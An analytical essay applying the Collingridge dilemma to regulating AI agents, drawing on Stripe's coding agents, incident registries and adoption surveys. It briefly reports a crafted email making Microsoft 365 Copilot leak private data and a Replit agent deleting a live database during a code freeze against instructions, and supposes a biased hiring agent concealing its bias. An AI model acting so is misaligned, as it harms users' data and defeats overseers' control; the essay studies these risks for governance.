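# The Collingridge dilemma and responses triggered by widespread use of AI agents

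## The control dilemma and the argument about AI agents

The Collingridge dilemma, or control dilemma, is a problem in governing technology. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Society can easily change a technology before anyone knows what harm it will do, but by the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive and slow. Collingridge drew his cases mainly from nuclear power, pollution and cars. Later writers have applied the dilemma to nanotechnology and artificial intelligence.

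The dilemma applies to AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. A regulator or a company may wait to restrict agents until data on their use confirm a risk. By then, firms may have built agents into their workflows, supplier contracts and other software, which would make the restriction harder to carry out.

### An agent inside a payments company

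Stripe's *Minions*, which the payments company published in February 2026, shows how agents can be built into a company's work. Minions are coding agents that work unattended. An engineer tags one in a Slack thread, and the agent reads the whole thread and its links, writes the code on a new cloud machine, runs the automatic checks and prepares a pull request, which is a proposed change to the company's shared code. If the change still fails its tests after two rounds, it goes back to the engineer. The agents write all the code, and people review every change.

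Stripe was merging over 1,000 such changes a week when it published the first part of *Minions*, and over 1,300 when it published the second part ten days later. InfoQ (2026) reported the higher figure in March. The code handles well over $1 trillion in payments a year. Engineers can start a minion from Slack, the internal documentation, the ticketing system or the tool that switches product features on and off. When a test gives erratic results, Stripe's systems open a ticket with a button that assigns the repair to a minion.

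Other firms are doing similar things. Block (2026), the payments company whose open-source agent goose Stripe copied and adapted, announced its own system in June. The system is designed to work across hundreds of services at once, and Block said that all its engineers regularly use AI. At Goldman Sachs, according to American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding*, engineers from the bank and from the AI company Anthropic worked with the bank's specialists to rethink trade accounting and onboarding around Anthropic's model, Claude. This changes the processes to suit the agent, which goes further than adding a tool to existing work.

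An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with limited human direction. Stripe's engineers contrast agents with workflows, in which software follows a fixed series of steps. In an agent, the language model chooses each step based on the result of the last one. Stripe's Minions combine the two, since fixed code always runs certain checks while the model decides how to write the code change, but they still count as agents.

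A *trigger* is a level of some indicator, set in advance, at which a stated response to a risk begins. For instance, a firm might rule that if agent-written changes cause more than two outages in a quarter, no agent may start work without an engineer's approval. A *usage signal* is data on how people use agents: how many they run, what permissions they grant, how long they let an agent work alone, and what goes wrong. Stripe's weekly count of merged changes is a usage signal that measures adoption but not, by itself, the quality of the changes.

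Definitions matter more for regulating AI agents than for regulating pesticides, for example. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists artificial intelligence among the technologies whose single name refers to a loose and shifting set of activities. A rule whose scope is set by that name can cover harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

### The dilemma and its two halves

Collingridge began with two conditions for avoiding a technology's unwanted effects: someone must know that the technology does or will do harm, and someone must be able to change it to avoid the harm. On page 19 of his 1980 book, he wrote that "during its early stages, when it can be controlled, not enough can be known" about the damage a technology will do to justify holding it back, and that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of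 Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) gives the fullest short account of how the two conditions fail to hold at the same time.

His example was the car. In 1908 its design and the rules for its use would have been easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen the smog, the lead in petrol or the drain on a finite fuel. By the time these effects were obvious, decades later, hardly anyone could do much about them.

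The dilemma is that people lack knowledge early and power late. Collingridge called these two halves the prediction horn and the control horn, and both are matters of degree. He wrote that early on people do not know enough to warrant control, and how much is enough depends on a standard of evidence that people choose. Late control is, in his words, costly and slow, but it may still be worth the money and the wait. Croy recasts the passage as a formal argument with a stronger conclusion, that control is either impossible or infeasible.

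According to Croy, Collingridge argued that the power to control a technology declines because technologies grow dependent on one another, so that changing one means changing many. Parson adds that people who come to have an interest in the technology's survival resist controls. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) mentions that users grow accustomed to a technology and form social practices around it. *Entrenchment* is the general name for this growth of dependence, which makes changing or removing a technology costly and slow.

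*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* also argues that the dilemma identifies a timing problem without explaining what keeps the necessary knowledge out of reach. This criticism is fair to the sentence on page 19 but less fair to Collingridge's work as a whole, which contains at least part of an explanation. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) draws attention to his account of dogmatism, in which experts commissioned by large organisations and governments tend to be optimistic about the technology, and secrecy or one-sided funding protects their findings from criticism. Some knowledge is therefore missing early on because nobody with the means to look for it had a reason to, and not only because it was impossible to obtain.

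Competition makes the dilemma worse, in Collingridge's view, because rival firms or states all try to perfect the same technology and stop exploring alternatives. Shen applies this to AI in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, arguing that states competing for advantage distort their own AI laws and learn less from one another's, so that policy reproduces the dilemma on top of the technical uncertainty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the policymaker's side of the problem the "evidence dilemma". It notes that agents' reliability is hard to evaluate as they gain autonomy and tools, and that when several agents interact, it can be hard to establish when and how a failure occurred. Both difficulties lengthen the early period in which nobody knows enough to regulate agents well.

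### The remedy that most citations leave out

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025), which defends the EU's AI Act, points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable. But most people who cite the dilemma stop at the sentence on page 19. Genus and Stirling found that the literature on responsible innovation cites Collingridge more often than it engages in depth with what he proposed.

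Most attempts to escape the dilemma try to predict a technology's effects better, with improved forecasts and probabilities for each outcome. Collingridge thought these attempts were doomed, so he started by giving up on prediction. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he held that nobody can ever fully justify a decision, and that people make decisions about new technology under ignorance, when they cannot even list the possible outcomes, let alone assign them probabilities. He argued that they can instead choose decisions that will be easy to correct.

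Collingridge calls a human decision *corrigible* if people can find and fix its mistakes quickly and cheaply, and if those mistakes do little damage in the meantime. (In AI safety research, "corrigible" describes an AI that accepts correction.) Corrigibility depends on monitoring, by which he meant continuously checking a decision's actual effects to find mistakes, so a single evaluation at the end of a pilot project would not count.

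A related concept is *control cost*, the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. If a change written by one of Stripe's minions contains a bug, the control cost may be an hour of an engineer's time. If the mistake was the decision to rely on minions, the control cost includes finding people to write some 1,300 changes a week, or doing without the changes. When nobody can estimate control cost in advance, Collingridge advised preferring options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if they turn out wrong.

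A technology is *insensitive to error* when people can discover and fix a mistaken decision quickly, and when the mistake makes little difference to the final result compared with the right choice. *Flexibility* means keeping future options open, above all by having several technical options available to avoid depending on any one of them. A system of many small units leaves more options than a system of a few very large ones, but it loses economies of scale.

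The distinction between corrigibility and controllability matters most for agents. Corrigibility, as Genus and Stirling explain it, is how easily specific errors can be corrected. Controllability is how effectively, cheaply and promptly a wider public can redirect a technology's overall development. A firm may be able to correct errors easily even when its overall course is hard to change. Stripe can presumably undo a bad change in minutes, but even many such fixes wouldn't show whether its customers, regulators or management could turn its engineering away from unattended agents if they came to want that.

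Collingridge does not use the term "control cost" entirely consistently. In a passage that Croy quotes, he treats correcting errors easily, controlling a system easily and keeping options open as three equivalent ways of deciding under ignorance, and he writes that people usually pay for them with "high control costs". In Genus and Stirling's reading, however, an easily controlled decision has a low control cost. The two uses are compatible if we separate the upfront cost of staying able to correct a mistake from the cost of the correction itself. Collingridge acknowledged that the upfront cost is high, but "control cost" here always means the cost of the correction.

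For some agents, paying more for corrigibility may achieve little. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill-switches and rollbacks, two standard means of correction, might not work for agents, and that correction may be impossible once an agent has taken a consequential and irreversible action. Effective human oversight can be expensive enough to undermine the reason for using an agent. Stripe largely avoids the problem by limiting what its minions can access. They run on isolated machines with no access to real customer data or live services, so a mistake stays on one machine until a person has reviewed the change. An agent that sends payments or emails lacks this protection. Corrigibility therefore depends heavily on which actions a firm lets an agent take, so two firms using the same model can face very different control costs.

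### Are agents an inflexible technology?

Collingridge also listed signs that a technology will be hard to correct: long lead time, large unit size, high capital cost and dependence on special infrastructure. He applied them to nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. Such technologies can bring economies of scale when all goes well, but if the decision to build them proves mistaken, the same features make the response slow and the control cost high.

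Stripe's account is detailed enough to try the signs on a working system of agents.

| Sign of inflexibility | What Stripe's minions show | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Long lead time | A machine for a new task is ready in 10 seconds; the whole system went from a copied open-source agent in late 2024 to over 1,000 merged changes a week by February 2026 | Low |
| Large units | One replaceable machine per task, with many running side by side | Low |
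| High capital cost | Rented cloud machines and a language model, plus engineers' time to build the system | Low for the firm, high for the makers of models |
| Special infrastructure | A custom-built agent program, instruction files throughout the code, and a shared server with nearly 500 tools | High, with exceptions |

AI agents have much shorter lead times and much smaller unit sizes than nuclear power stations, so a firm that regrets adopting an agent is not left with a half-finished construction project. The capital cost is also low for the adopting firm, because other companies bear the expense of training and serving the models.

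Agents begin to resemble the technologies that worried Collingridge when they rely on shared infrastructure. Stripe's tool server, Toolshed, supplies hundreds of different agents, and any tool an engineer adds becomes available to all of them at once. Individual minions are small and replaceable, but they all depend on Toolshed, which is large. But Stripe built its cloud machines and its more than three million tests for human engineers, long before coding agents existed, and both would keep their value if the agents went. The company also converts its instruction files for use with other suppliers' agents, which makes it easier to change agents without rewriting the instructions.

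The four signs cannot detect every kind of inflexibility. Collingridge chose them with large physical works in mind, where inflexibility is visible in physical structures and debt. Software can become inflexible because it has many small connections, even though each one is easy to make and cut. His general account of entrenchment, in which changing one thing means changing many others, fits this case better than his list of signs does. A low score on unit size is good evidence that a firm can switch off any one agent, but weak evidence that it can do without agents.

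### The hedging circle

Another of Collingridge's ideas, the *hedging circle*, bears directly on how to read usage signals. His example was electricity. Planners expect demand to grow, forecast generously to be safe, and build power stations to match. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, so the forecast looks right. Because the planners think of error as failing to meet expected demand, building more large central power stations always seems safer than small local generation or saving energy. They never test whether demand would have stayed lower if they had built less.

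Something similar could happen with agents. A company expects agents to do more of its work, so it connects them to more tools and adds buttons for starting them in more places. Staff press the buttons, usage rises, and management takes the rise as proof that the company needs agents. Management sees the mistake to avoid as having too few agents and falling behind competitors, while nobody accounts for the disadvantage of being unable to stop using them. Stripe's figures do not show whether this is happening there. The increase from 1,000 to 1,300 merged changes a week is equally consistent with a useful tool spreading on its merits and with a hedging circle. Usage grows partly because of earlier decisions to make agents easy to use, so growth alone cannot show how much people would miss them.

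### What the critics say

Croy objects to the remedy on philosophical grounds. Corrigibility costs money, so anyone who takes Collingridge's advice has to decide how much to spend on it. That requires estimating the cost of monitoring, the cost of errors and the time correction will take. But if nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. People are therefore least able to follow Collingridge's advice in the early days of a technology, when it is supposed to help most.

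He is equally unconvinced by flexibility. Every decision closes some options and opens others, and the number that remain is practically infinite, so keeping *more* options open is an empty goal. People want to keep the desirable options open, but identifying those requires the kind of prediction that Collingridge ruled out. Mistakes are certain, but they may not be grave or frequent enough to justify the expense of guarding against them. When time is short, as in the search for an AIDS treatment or a race to be first to market, a less flexible course can be the reasonable one.

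Collingridge addressed part of this in *Critical Decision Making* (1982), where he argued that one can judge a system's flexibility without knowing how it will interact with its surroundings. For example, one can see that a small plant is easier to close than a large one without knowing why anyone might want to close it. Croy replies that this shows only which system is more flexible, not whether the flexibility is worth the trade-offs, which depends on what goes wrong.

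Croy seems to be right on this last point, and it applies to agents too, because nobody can justify a trigger or a costly fallback without some view of how bad the harm might be. His first objection has less force for agents in 2026 than it had for cars in 1908. A firm can estimate fairly well what it costs to keep staff who could do an agent's work, or to support a second supplier, and it can observe how often agents make ordinary mistakes. But it lacks figures for rare and severe failures.

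Croy argues that most technologies fall between the dilemma's two cases, neither completely unknown nor understood too late, because people learn about them gradually. Early on, people should pursue varied options, including some that are corrigible, and they can commit to fewer as their predictions improve. He applied this to teaching software and found that systems that support a teacher's decision are easier to correct than systems that make the decision instead, because the teacher can still adapt when something unexpected happens. Stripe's engineers can use either kind of system, working through a change with an assistant such as Cursor or Claude or handing the whole task to a minion. By Croy's reasoning, Stripe has an interest in making sure engineers continue to work with assistants, even if minions are faster.

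Genus and Stirling are more sympathetic to Collingridge, and their main criticism is political. He wanted the people a technology affects to have a say, and he wanted monitoring to continue for as long as debate is possible. But he did not explain how to determine in advance who counts as affected, how to include them in the decision, or how they could influence it against more powerful interests. Genus and Stirling also see a tension between his preference for small steps and problems such as climate change, which seem to call for rapid, sweeping change.

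Collingridge left open the question of who decides, and this gap matters for agents. If Stripe's minions introduced a fault into payment code, the first affected might be shopkeepers, their customers and the banks on the other side of the transaction, none of whom chose the agents or can turn them off. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) fills part of the gap with the notion of *authoritative corrigibility*, an institution's capacity to connect a well-founded challenge to a decision that can change practice. This requires a route for recording evidence, access to a responsible authority, a reasoned response that others can review, and the practical power to carry out the response. An advisory panel fails this test if its findings never reach the people in charge of contracts or deployment. A firm that keeps its agents after a proper review can pass if it documents its reasons and can still revise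 the decision.

The responses listed in *Who Can Change Course?* include *vendor exit* and *agent exit*, which are easy to confuse. Vendor exit means replacing one supplier's agent with another's, while agent exit means returning the task from agents to people or ordinary software. A firm may find vendor exit easy and agent exit nearly impossible.

A more recent criticism, made in *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025), is that flexibility often shrinks in practice to periodic evaluation, and that relying on it can push early ethical thinking into the background. A trigger partly addresses the first problem. Whoever sets the trigger has to name the response beforehand, so a review that finds the indicator over the limit cannot simply end in another review.

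### The argument about agents

With these concepts in place, the case against waiting for confirmation takes four steps:

1. Usage signals confirm a risk only after people have adopted agents widely.
2. Wide adoption entrenches agents.
3. Entrenchment makes restriction costly and slow.
4. So a trigger that waits for confirmation fires when its response is least affordable.

Step 1 is narrower than Collingridge's claim about knowledge because it concerns only one source of evidence and leaves room for others, such as laboratory tests or experience with similar technologies. It is also unlikely to hold for every risk, since, as Parson argues, people can often foresee harm from a new technology when the way the harm comes about is already familiar. The word "confirm" is important because a handful of incidents may suggest a risk long before there is enough data to establish how common it is.

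Step 2 conflates adoption with entrenchment, which usually occur together but don't have to. Adoption is how many people use agents and how much they use them, while entrenchment is how badly those people would manage without them. A firm could use agents everywhere and still keep the staff, skills and older software it would need to carry on without them.

Step 3 is stronger for some restrictions than for others. If the fault is in one supplier's agent, vendor exit may be enough and may be cheap. If all agents of a certain kind share the risk, changing supplier doesn't reduce it, and the relevant cost is the cost of agent exit.

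Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if dependence sets in no later than confirmation, which the list does not state. As a hypothetical example, if data from one firm in twenty were enough to confirm a certain risk, and dependence became serious only when a third of firms used agents, a trigger that waited for confirmation would fire in time. If the two figures were swapped, it would fire too late. Whether dependence or confirmation comes first could well differ between risks, and between fields such as coding and banking.

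Delay after the trigger fires adds to the problem. *Response lag* is the time between a trigger firing and the restriction taking effect, during which adoption can keep rising. *Exit time* is the time an organisation needs to stop using an agent and restore an acceptable level of work. If an organisation's exit time is longer than the notice it receives, it must either break the rule or let its service suffer. A regulator who foresees this will be tempted to grant extensions, which lengthen the lag.

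The conclusion is only about how the cost of restricting agents late compares with the cost of restricting them earlier, not how either cost compares with the harm from agents. A restriction can be well worth imposing even when it is most expensive, as many people would say of the rules that eventually took lead out of petrol.

There are two ways out of the dilemma. One is to trigger the response earlier, on weaker evidence, which means lowering the standard of what is "enough to warrant" control and accepting some false alarms. The other is to keep agents easy to remove, so that a late response remains feasible. This is Collingridge's own remedy, and it burdens everyone who keeps a fallback they may never need. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) offers a similar pair, early prediction and agile regulation, but agile regulation makes the rule easy to change rather than the agents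 easy to remove. If firms cannot stop using agents without halting their work, a regulator gains very little from being able to rewrite the rule overnight.

The two ways out also reinforce each other, because a false alarm does less harm when removal is easy, which makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence. The same reasoning supports a *staged response*, which starts with easy, reversible measures and tightens as evidence grows. For example, requiring an engineer's approval before an agent starts work is easy to impose and lift, and it takes far less proof to justify than a ban.

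## What usage signals can confirm, and when

The case against waiting begins with the claim that usage signals confirm a risk only after people have adopted agents widely. That depends on what a signal measures. *Exposure* means people use agents where a failure could hurt them. A *hazard* is a way an agent can fail and do damage. *Harm* means somebody has lost data, money or something else that matters. Adoption counts measure only exposure. A count could show that 40% of large firms run agents, but not whether those agents are harmless or about to delete the firms' records.

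*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) separates hazards from harms in a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events. In June 2025, researchers demonstrated that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office software, leak private data without the user clicking on anything in the email. Nobody documented a customer losing data this way, so the registry lists the case as a demonstration. An example of a harm came in July 2025, when a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when no changes are allowed, despite repeated instructions to leave the code alone.

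Of the 487 records, 285 come from researchers' demonstrations or from people reporting vulnerabilities responsibly, and only five of those involved actual harm. People evidently learn about many hazards by looking for them, without usage data or victims. The registry over-represents whoever publishes most, so it can't show how risky agents are in general. Its authors also work for a company that sells security products for agents.

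### From a deleted database to a published count

Usage data can confirm a harm only after someone adopts an agent, the agent does damage, someone notices, someone traces the damage to the agent, and someone publishes the case in a form that others can count.

The Replit deletion went through the first four steps quickly. A user had given a coding task to an agent that could issue several consequential commands without asking for approval each time. The missing database was hard to overlook, and there was little doubt about the cause because the agent had been working on that task. The case became public the same month, but the registry that lets anyone compare it with similar cases did not appear until September 2026, fourteen months later.

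If the same agent had leaked the data, for example by copying customer records to a place where outsiders could read them, confirmation could have taken much longer. Nothing would be missing, so the firm might learn of the leak only when the records turned up elsewhere. If the agent had worked under an employee's login, the logs would record the copying as the employee's. The firm would also have little reason to tell anyone unless the law required it.

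*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) assesses three measures that could shorten these steps: identifiers that show which agent took part in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and logs of what agents do. Identifiers would mainly speed up attribution, and monitoring would speed up detection. Logs could help with both if someone reads them.

Attributing an incident to an AI agent remains difficult even after the incident is public. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) searched two public repositories holding 3,754 records of AI incidents. Reports of agent failures don't always name an agent in the title, so counting titles that contain the word "agent" would have missed some cases. The researchers therefore used three search routes and compiled a list of 98 agent products to look up. They found 979 candidates, removed duplicates, checked the rest against the original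 reports and kept 695.

Published cases also tend to leave out the facts that a regulator would most want. Kumar and colleagues could not determine from the sources which tools the agent had access to in any of their 487 records, and for 390 records they found no information on whether a safeguard had worked. The registry can therefore confirm that agents delete data, but it cannot show how often excessive permissions were to blame.

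It also can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents were running without incident. Rare failures are especially hard to observe. Suppose a failure affects one deployment in 10,000 each year, independently of the others. The chance that a regulator watching *n* deployments sees at least one failure in a year is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. With 1,000 deployments the chance is about 10%, and reaching 95% takes about 30,000. If only one failure in five is detected, attributed and published, the number needed rises to about 150,000. For a failure that affects one deployment in 100, about 1,500 deployments are enough on the same assumptions. The first premise is therefore much stronger for rare failures than for common ones.

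### What the measurements from 2025 and 2026 show

Some of the most detailed data on how people use agents come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) from agents that customers built on its models. It also studied Claude Code, its own coding agent, whose sessions it can follow from start to finish.

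In Claude Code, the median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. New users let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

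These two results would affect a trigger in opposite ways, because approvals suggest that people supervise agents less as they gain experience, while interruptions suggest that they supervise more. Anthropic thinks experienced users switch from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but Anthropic also acknowledges that they may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. A trigger based on either number alone could easily fire because working habits had changed, even if the risk had not.

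The sample of tool calls is more informative about hazards. About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls, and manual checks found that it sometimes labelled calls as involving a person when none was involved, so the true share is probably below 73%. Anthropic also couldn't tell real actions from tests, or see whether a customer's staff reviewed the result later. The study measures exposure well and hazards roughly, but it does not count harms.

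In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute examined 177,436 public tools built on the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. Tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending money, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Download counts were available for only about a fifth of the servers that supply the tools. They also don't show whether an agent ever called a tool after somebody installed it, and Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

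That weakness is partly an advantage for early warning. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added one to its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. Stein has also used the method to track tools for financial transactions, in a trial with the UK's financial authorities. A regulator who watched such tools could see a hazardous permission spread among developers before most businesses had it.

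Official business surveys are more representative, but they mostly ask about AI in general. The largest, the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, samples about 1.2 million businesses, and roughly 10% responded while it was asking additional questions about AI (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 2026). *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) puts AI use at between 17% and 20% of businesses from December 2025 to May 2026. In November 2025, the bureau changed its question from AI use in "producing goods or services" to AI use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A trigger tied to this series could have fired because of the new wording.

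The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found in *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (2026) that AI use among businesses with 10 or more employees rose from about 12% in September 2023 to 35% in June 2026. It gives separate figures for language models, image tools and robotics, but none for agents. The ONS also found that 55% of workers say they use AI for work or education. The 35% and 55% figures cover different groups, but the gap suggests that some staff use AI without their employer counting it.

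*AI Adoption Research*, a survey by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, asks about agents. Interviewers telephoned 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025. About 16% used AI, and 7% of those used agentic AI, or about 1% of all the businesses. The interviewers spoke to whoever was responsible for technology, so the survey misses agents that staff use unofficially.

The consultancy McKinsey reports far higher numbers. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) report that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion say they are scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* adds that the survey had 1,719 responses and no more than 12% of all respondents were scaling agents in any one business function.

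These surveys are a year apart and differ in which firms they cover and what they count as using agents. If a regulator had set a trigger at a fifth of businesses using agents, nobody could say with confidence whether that level had been reached.

| Source | Latest data | Published | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early 2026 | 18 February 2026 | Autonomy, approvals and types of action, for one supplier |
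| Stein | February 2026 | March 2026 | Tools that developers publish and install |
| U.S. Census Bureau | 3 May 2026 | May 2026 | Use of AI in general |
| ONS | 28 June 2026 | 20 July 2026 | Use of AI by type, without agents |
| DSIT | 2 May 2025 | February 2026 | Use of AI by type, including agents |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 8 June 2026 | 25 August 2026 | Respondents whose organisations are scaling agents |
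| Kumar and colleagues | 5 September 2026 | September 2026 | Disclosed hazards and harms, without rates |

Most of these data came out within three months, but answers to more detailed questions can take longer. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) reports that the bureau began asking its additional AI questions on 17 November 2025 and released the answers on 7 May 2026. Even a few months' delay matters when use grows this fast. In a later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reported that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on the code-sharing site GitHub had more than doubled since late 2025.

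But the longer delay in official statistics may come before the survey starts, in deciding to ask about agents. The ONS figures still had no category for agents more than a year after DSIT's interviews.

### Parson's objection

Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* disputes Collingridge's assumption that when a technology is new, its risks are poorly understood too. Even when an industrial process is new, the pollutants it releases follow known chemistry, so people can predict much of the damage without understanding every detail of the process. Parson counts most of the big successes in environmental and safety regulation over the previous forty years as cases of this kind.

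Parson distinguishes three types of risk that societies have managed fairly well and three that they have found harder to manage. The table lists the agent risks that most closely match each type.

| Type of risk | Parson's examples | Closest agent risk |
|---|---|---|
| Easier: new technology, familiar mechanism | Air pollutants from combustion | Data loss or leaks through excessive permissions |
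| Easier: precaution built into equipment and routines | Nuclear power, civil aviation | Failures in tightly controlled uses, such as payments |
| Easier: risk from scientific research itself | Early recombinant DNA experiments, particle colliders | Failures of experimental agents inside a laboratory |
| Harder: newly discovered mechanism | Smog from car exhaust, ozone loss from CFCs | Unexpected failures when many agents interact |
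| Harder: risk that depends on how people respond | Smartphones and driving safety | Over-reliance and loss of human skill |
| Harder: loosely defined technology | Synthetic biology, artificial intelligence | Risks of "AI agents" treated as one category |

Excessive permissions clearly belong in the first row. An agent deletes a database with the same kind of command a careless employee would use, and limiting access is an old remedy. Kumar and colleagues list 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which did real harm, and the causes they describe include destructive commands. Attacks through hidden instructions, as in the Copilot demonstration, are newer, but researchers had described the technique by 2023, so by 2025 it was a known way for agents to fail.

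The timing of the Replit case also counts against the first premise. The case came only two months after DSIT finished interviews for a survey that found agents in about 1% of UK businesses. The survey probably missed many individual developers, and the UK is only one country, but adoption across the economy was clearly still low. The case could not show how common such deletions were, but it confirmed that they happen, which is enough to justify an easy precaution such as denying coding agents write access to live databases.

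People do not always act on risks they can foresee. Parson notes that they put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up, even though this risk was among the easier ones to foresee. Regulation caught up because its advocates could keep making their case as the problem grew. That works only if the damage builds gradually and people can still reverse it, unlike a firm's loss of its only copy of a database. This is one reason Parson is interested in early controls that regulators can adjust.

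The second row of the table offers only limited reassurance about AI agents. Nuclear power and aviation became safer despite poor early knowledge because relatively few, technically competent organisations ran them, with several layers of protection and broad support for strict control. A payments company could run its agents in a similar way. But the agents in Anthropic's sample came from thousands of customers, and few of those customers are likely to record near misses as carefully as an airline does.

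The first premise hardly matters for experimental agents, because there are no usage data from outside the laboratory to wait for and the organisation running the experiment can stop it. In two of Parson's research cases, both in biology, scientists or their funders paused the work while experts assessed the danger.

### Risks that usage data confirm late, or never

The premise is strongest for failures that arise between agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts these failures by who governs the agents. One organisation may control them all, several organisations may share a set of rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. In the first case, the organisation can test the whole system and record what happens in it. In the other two, no single organisation's controls can address some of the failures that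 may arise, so each firm may find that its own agent behaved as intended.

Chan and colleagues compare the general mechanism to the flash crash of 2010, in which automated trading programs entered a destabilising feedback loop, and note that agents built on the same model may share the same faults. People can therefore foresee that agents might interact badly, but not which combinations will do so or how many agents it will take. Simulations can narrow this down. But a failure that needs tens of thousands of agents acting at once can't occur in practice until that many are running, and usage data can confirm it only after that. Stein describes the structural risks of large-scale use as mostly theoretical so far, which is to be expected early on whether or not the danger is real.

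Loss of human skill is even harder to confirm. In Chan and colleagues' example of a slow and scattered harm, a company asks an agent to screen, interview and hire the people who will contribute most over the long term, and then to analyse their performance. If the agent is biased, its own analysis may hide the problem, which might become visible only when someone compares many companies. Skill could decline unnoticed in the same way. Anthropic's later analysis found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, but that figure measures exposure and would be the same whether their own programming was getting better or worse.

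As long as the agent works, usage data may never reveal that people have lost the skill to do the task themselves. Detecting the loss would require testing how well they do the task without the agent, ideally starting before they depend on it. The dilemma's first premise is too optimistic for this risk, because it assumes that wide adoption will eventually produce the evidence.

The premise therefore holds for the frequency of rare failures and for most failures between different organisations' agents, but not for the basic security and permission problems of individual agents, where demonstrations and a few early incidents are enough to justify modest precautions. A single trigger for "AI agents" would cover all of these problems, so its designers would have to either wait too long to act on permissions or act on the rest with very little evidence.

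## How agents become hard to remove

The second premise of the case against waiting is that wide adoption entrenches agents. This depends on what a firm changes when it starts using agents and whether it could reverse those changes. Some changes tie a firm to one supplier, which obstructs vendor exit, while others leave it unable to do the work without agents, which obstructs agent exit.

### What ties a firm to its agents

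**Workflows.** Suppose a bank used to open business accounts in five steps, each handled by a different team, but now an agent runs all the checks at once and two people review the cases it flags. Switching off the agent would not bring back the five teams, their forms or the managers who knew how long each step took. Goldman Sachs's redesign of trade accounting and onboarding around Claude could have this effect if Goldman lets the old process lapse.

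**Prompts, tools and memory.** *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of technology executives by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. A year earlier, most companies had designed their applications so that they could easily swap one model for another. Agents made this harder because they work in many steps, and a different result at one step can disrupt every later step. One executive said the company had written pages of instructions and tuned all its prompts for OpenAI, and that changing models could now take a lot of engineering time. Stored memory could also make switching harder. If an agent has spent a year noting how each client likes to receive invoices, a new supplier's agent may not be able to use the notes.

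But the same survey found that companies were doing less fine-tuning (training a model further on their own data) and relying more on prompts, which are easier to move.

**Staff.** A firm that hands work to agents may lay off the people who used to do it or stop hiring new ones. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, cites payroll data showing that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 20% between late 2022 and September 2025. It also warns that companies that hire no junior developers today will have no senior ones in five to ten years. Much of the fall came before coding agents were common, and AI may not have caused all of it.

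**Security approvals.** Before an agent can read customer records, a security team may need to check where the product sends data and who can control it. The approval covers only that product, so a replacement has to go through the same process. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a second Andreessen Horowitz survey, in which 65% of companies preferred established suppliers when they had the choice, for reasons including trust and simpler purchasing.

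**Contracts.** A supplier contract may include a minimum spend or a long notice period. But most executives in the 2025 survey preferred to pay for AI applications by usage, and a firm that pays this way can reduce its bill by using the agent less. A firm's promises to its own customers may bind it more tightly. If an insurer guarantees a decision on every claim within an hour because its agents can manage that, it might break that guarantee by returning the work to people.

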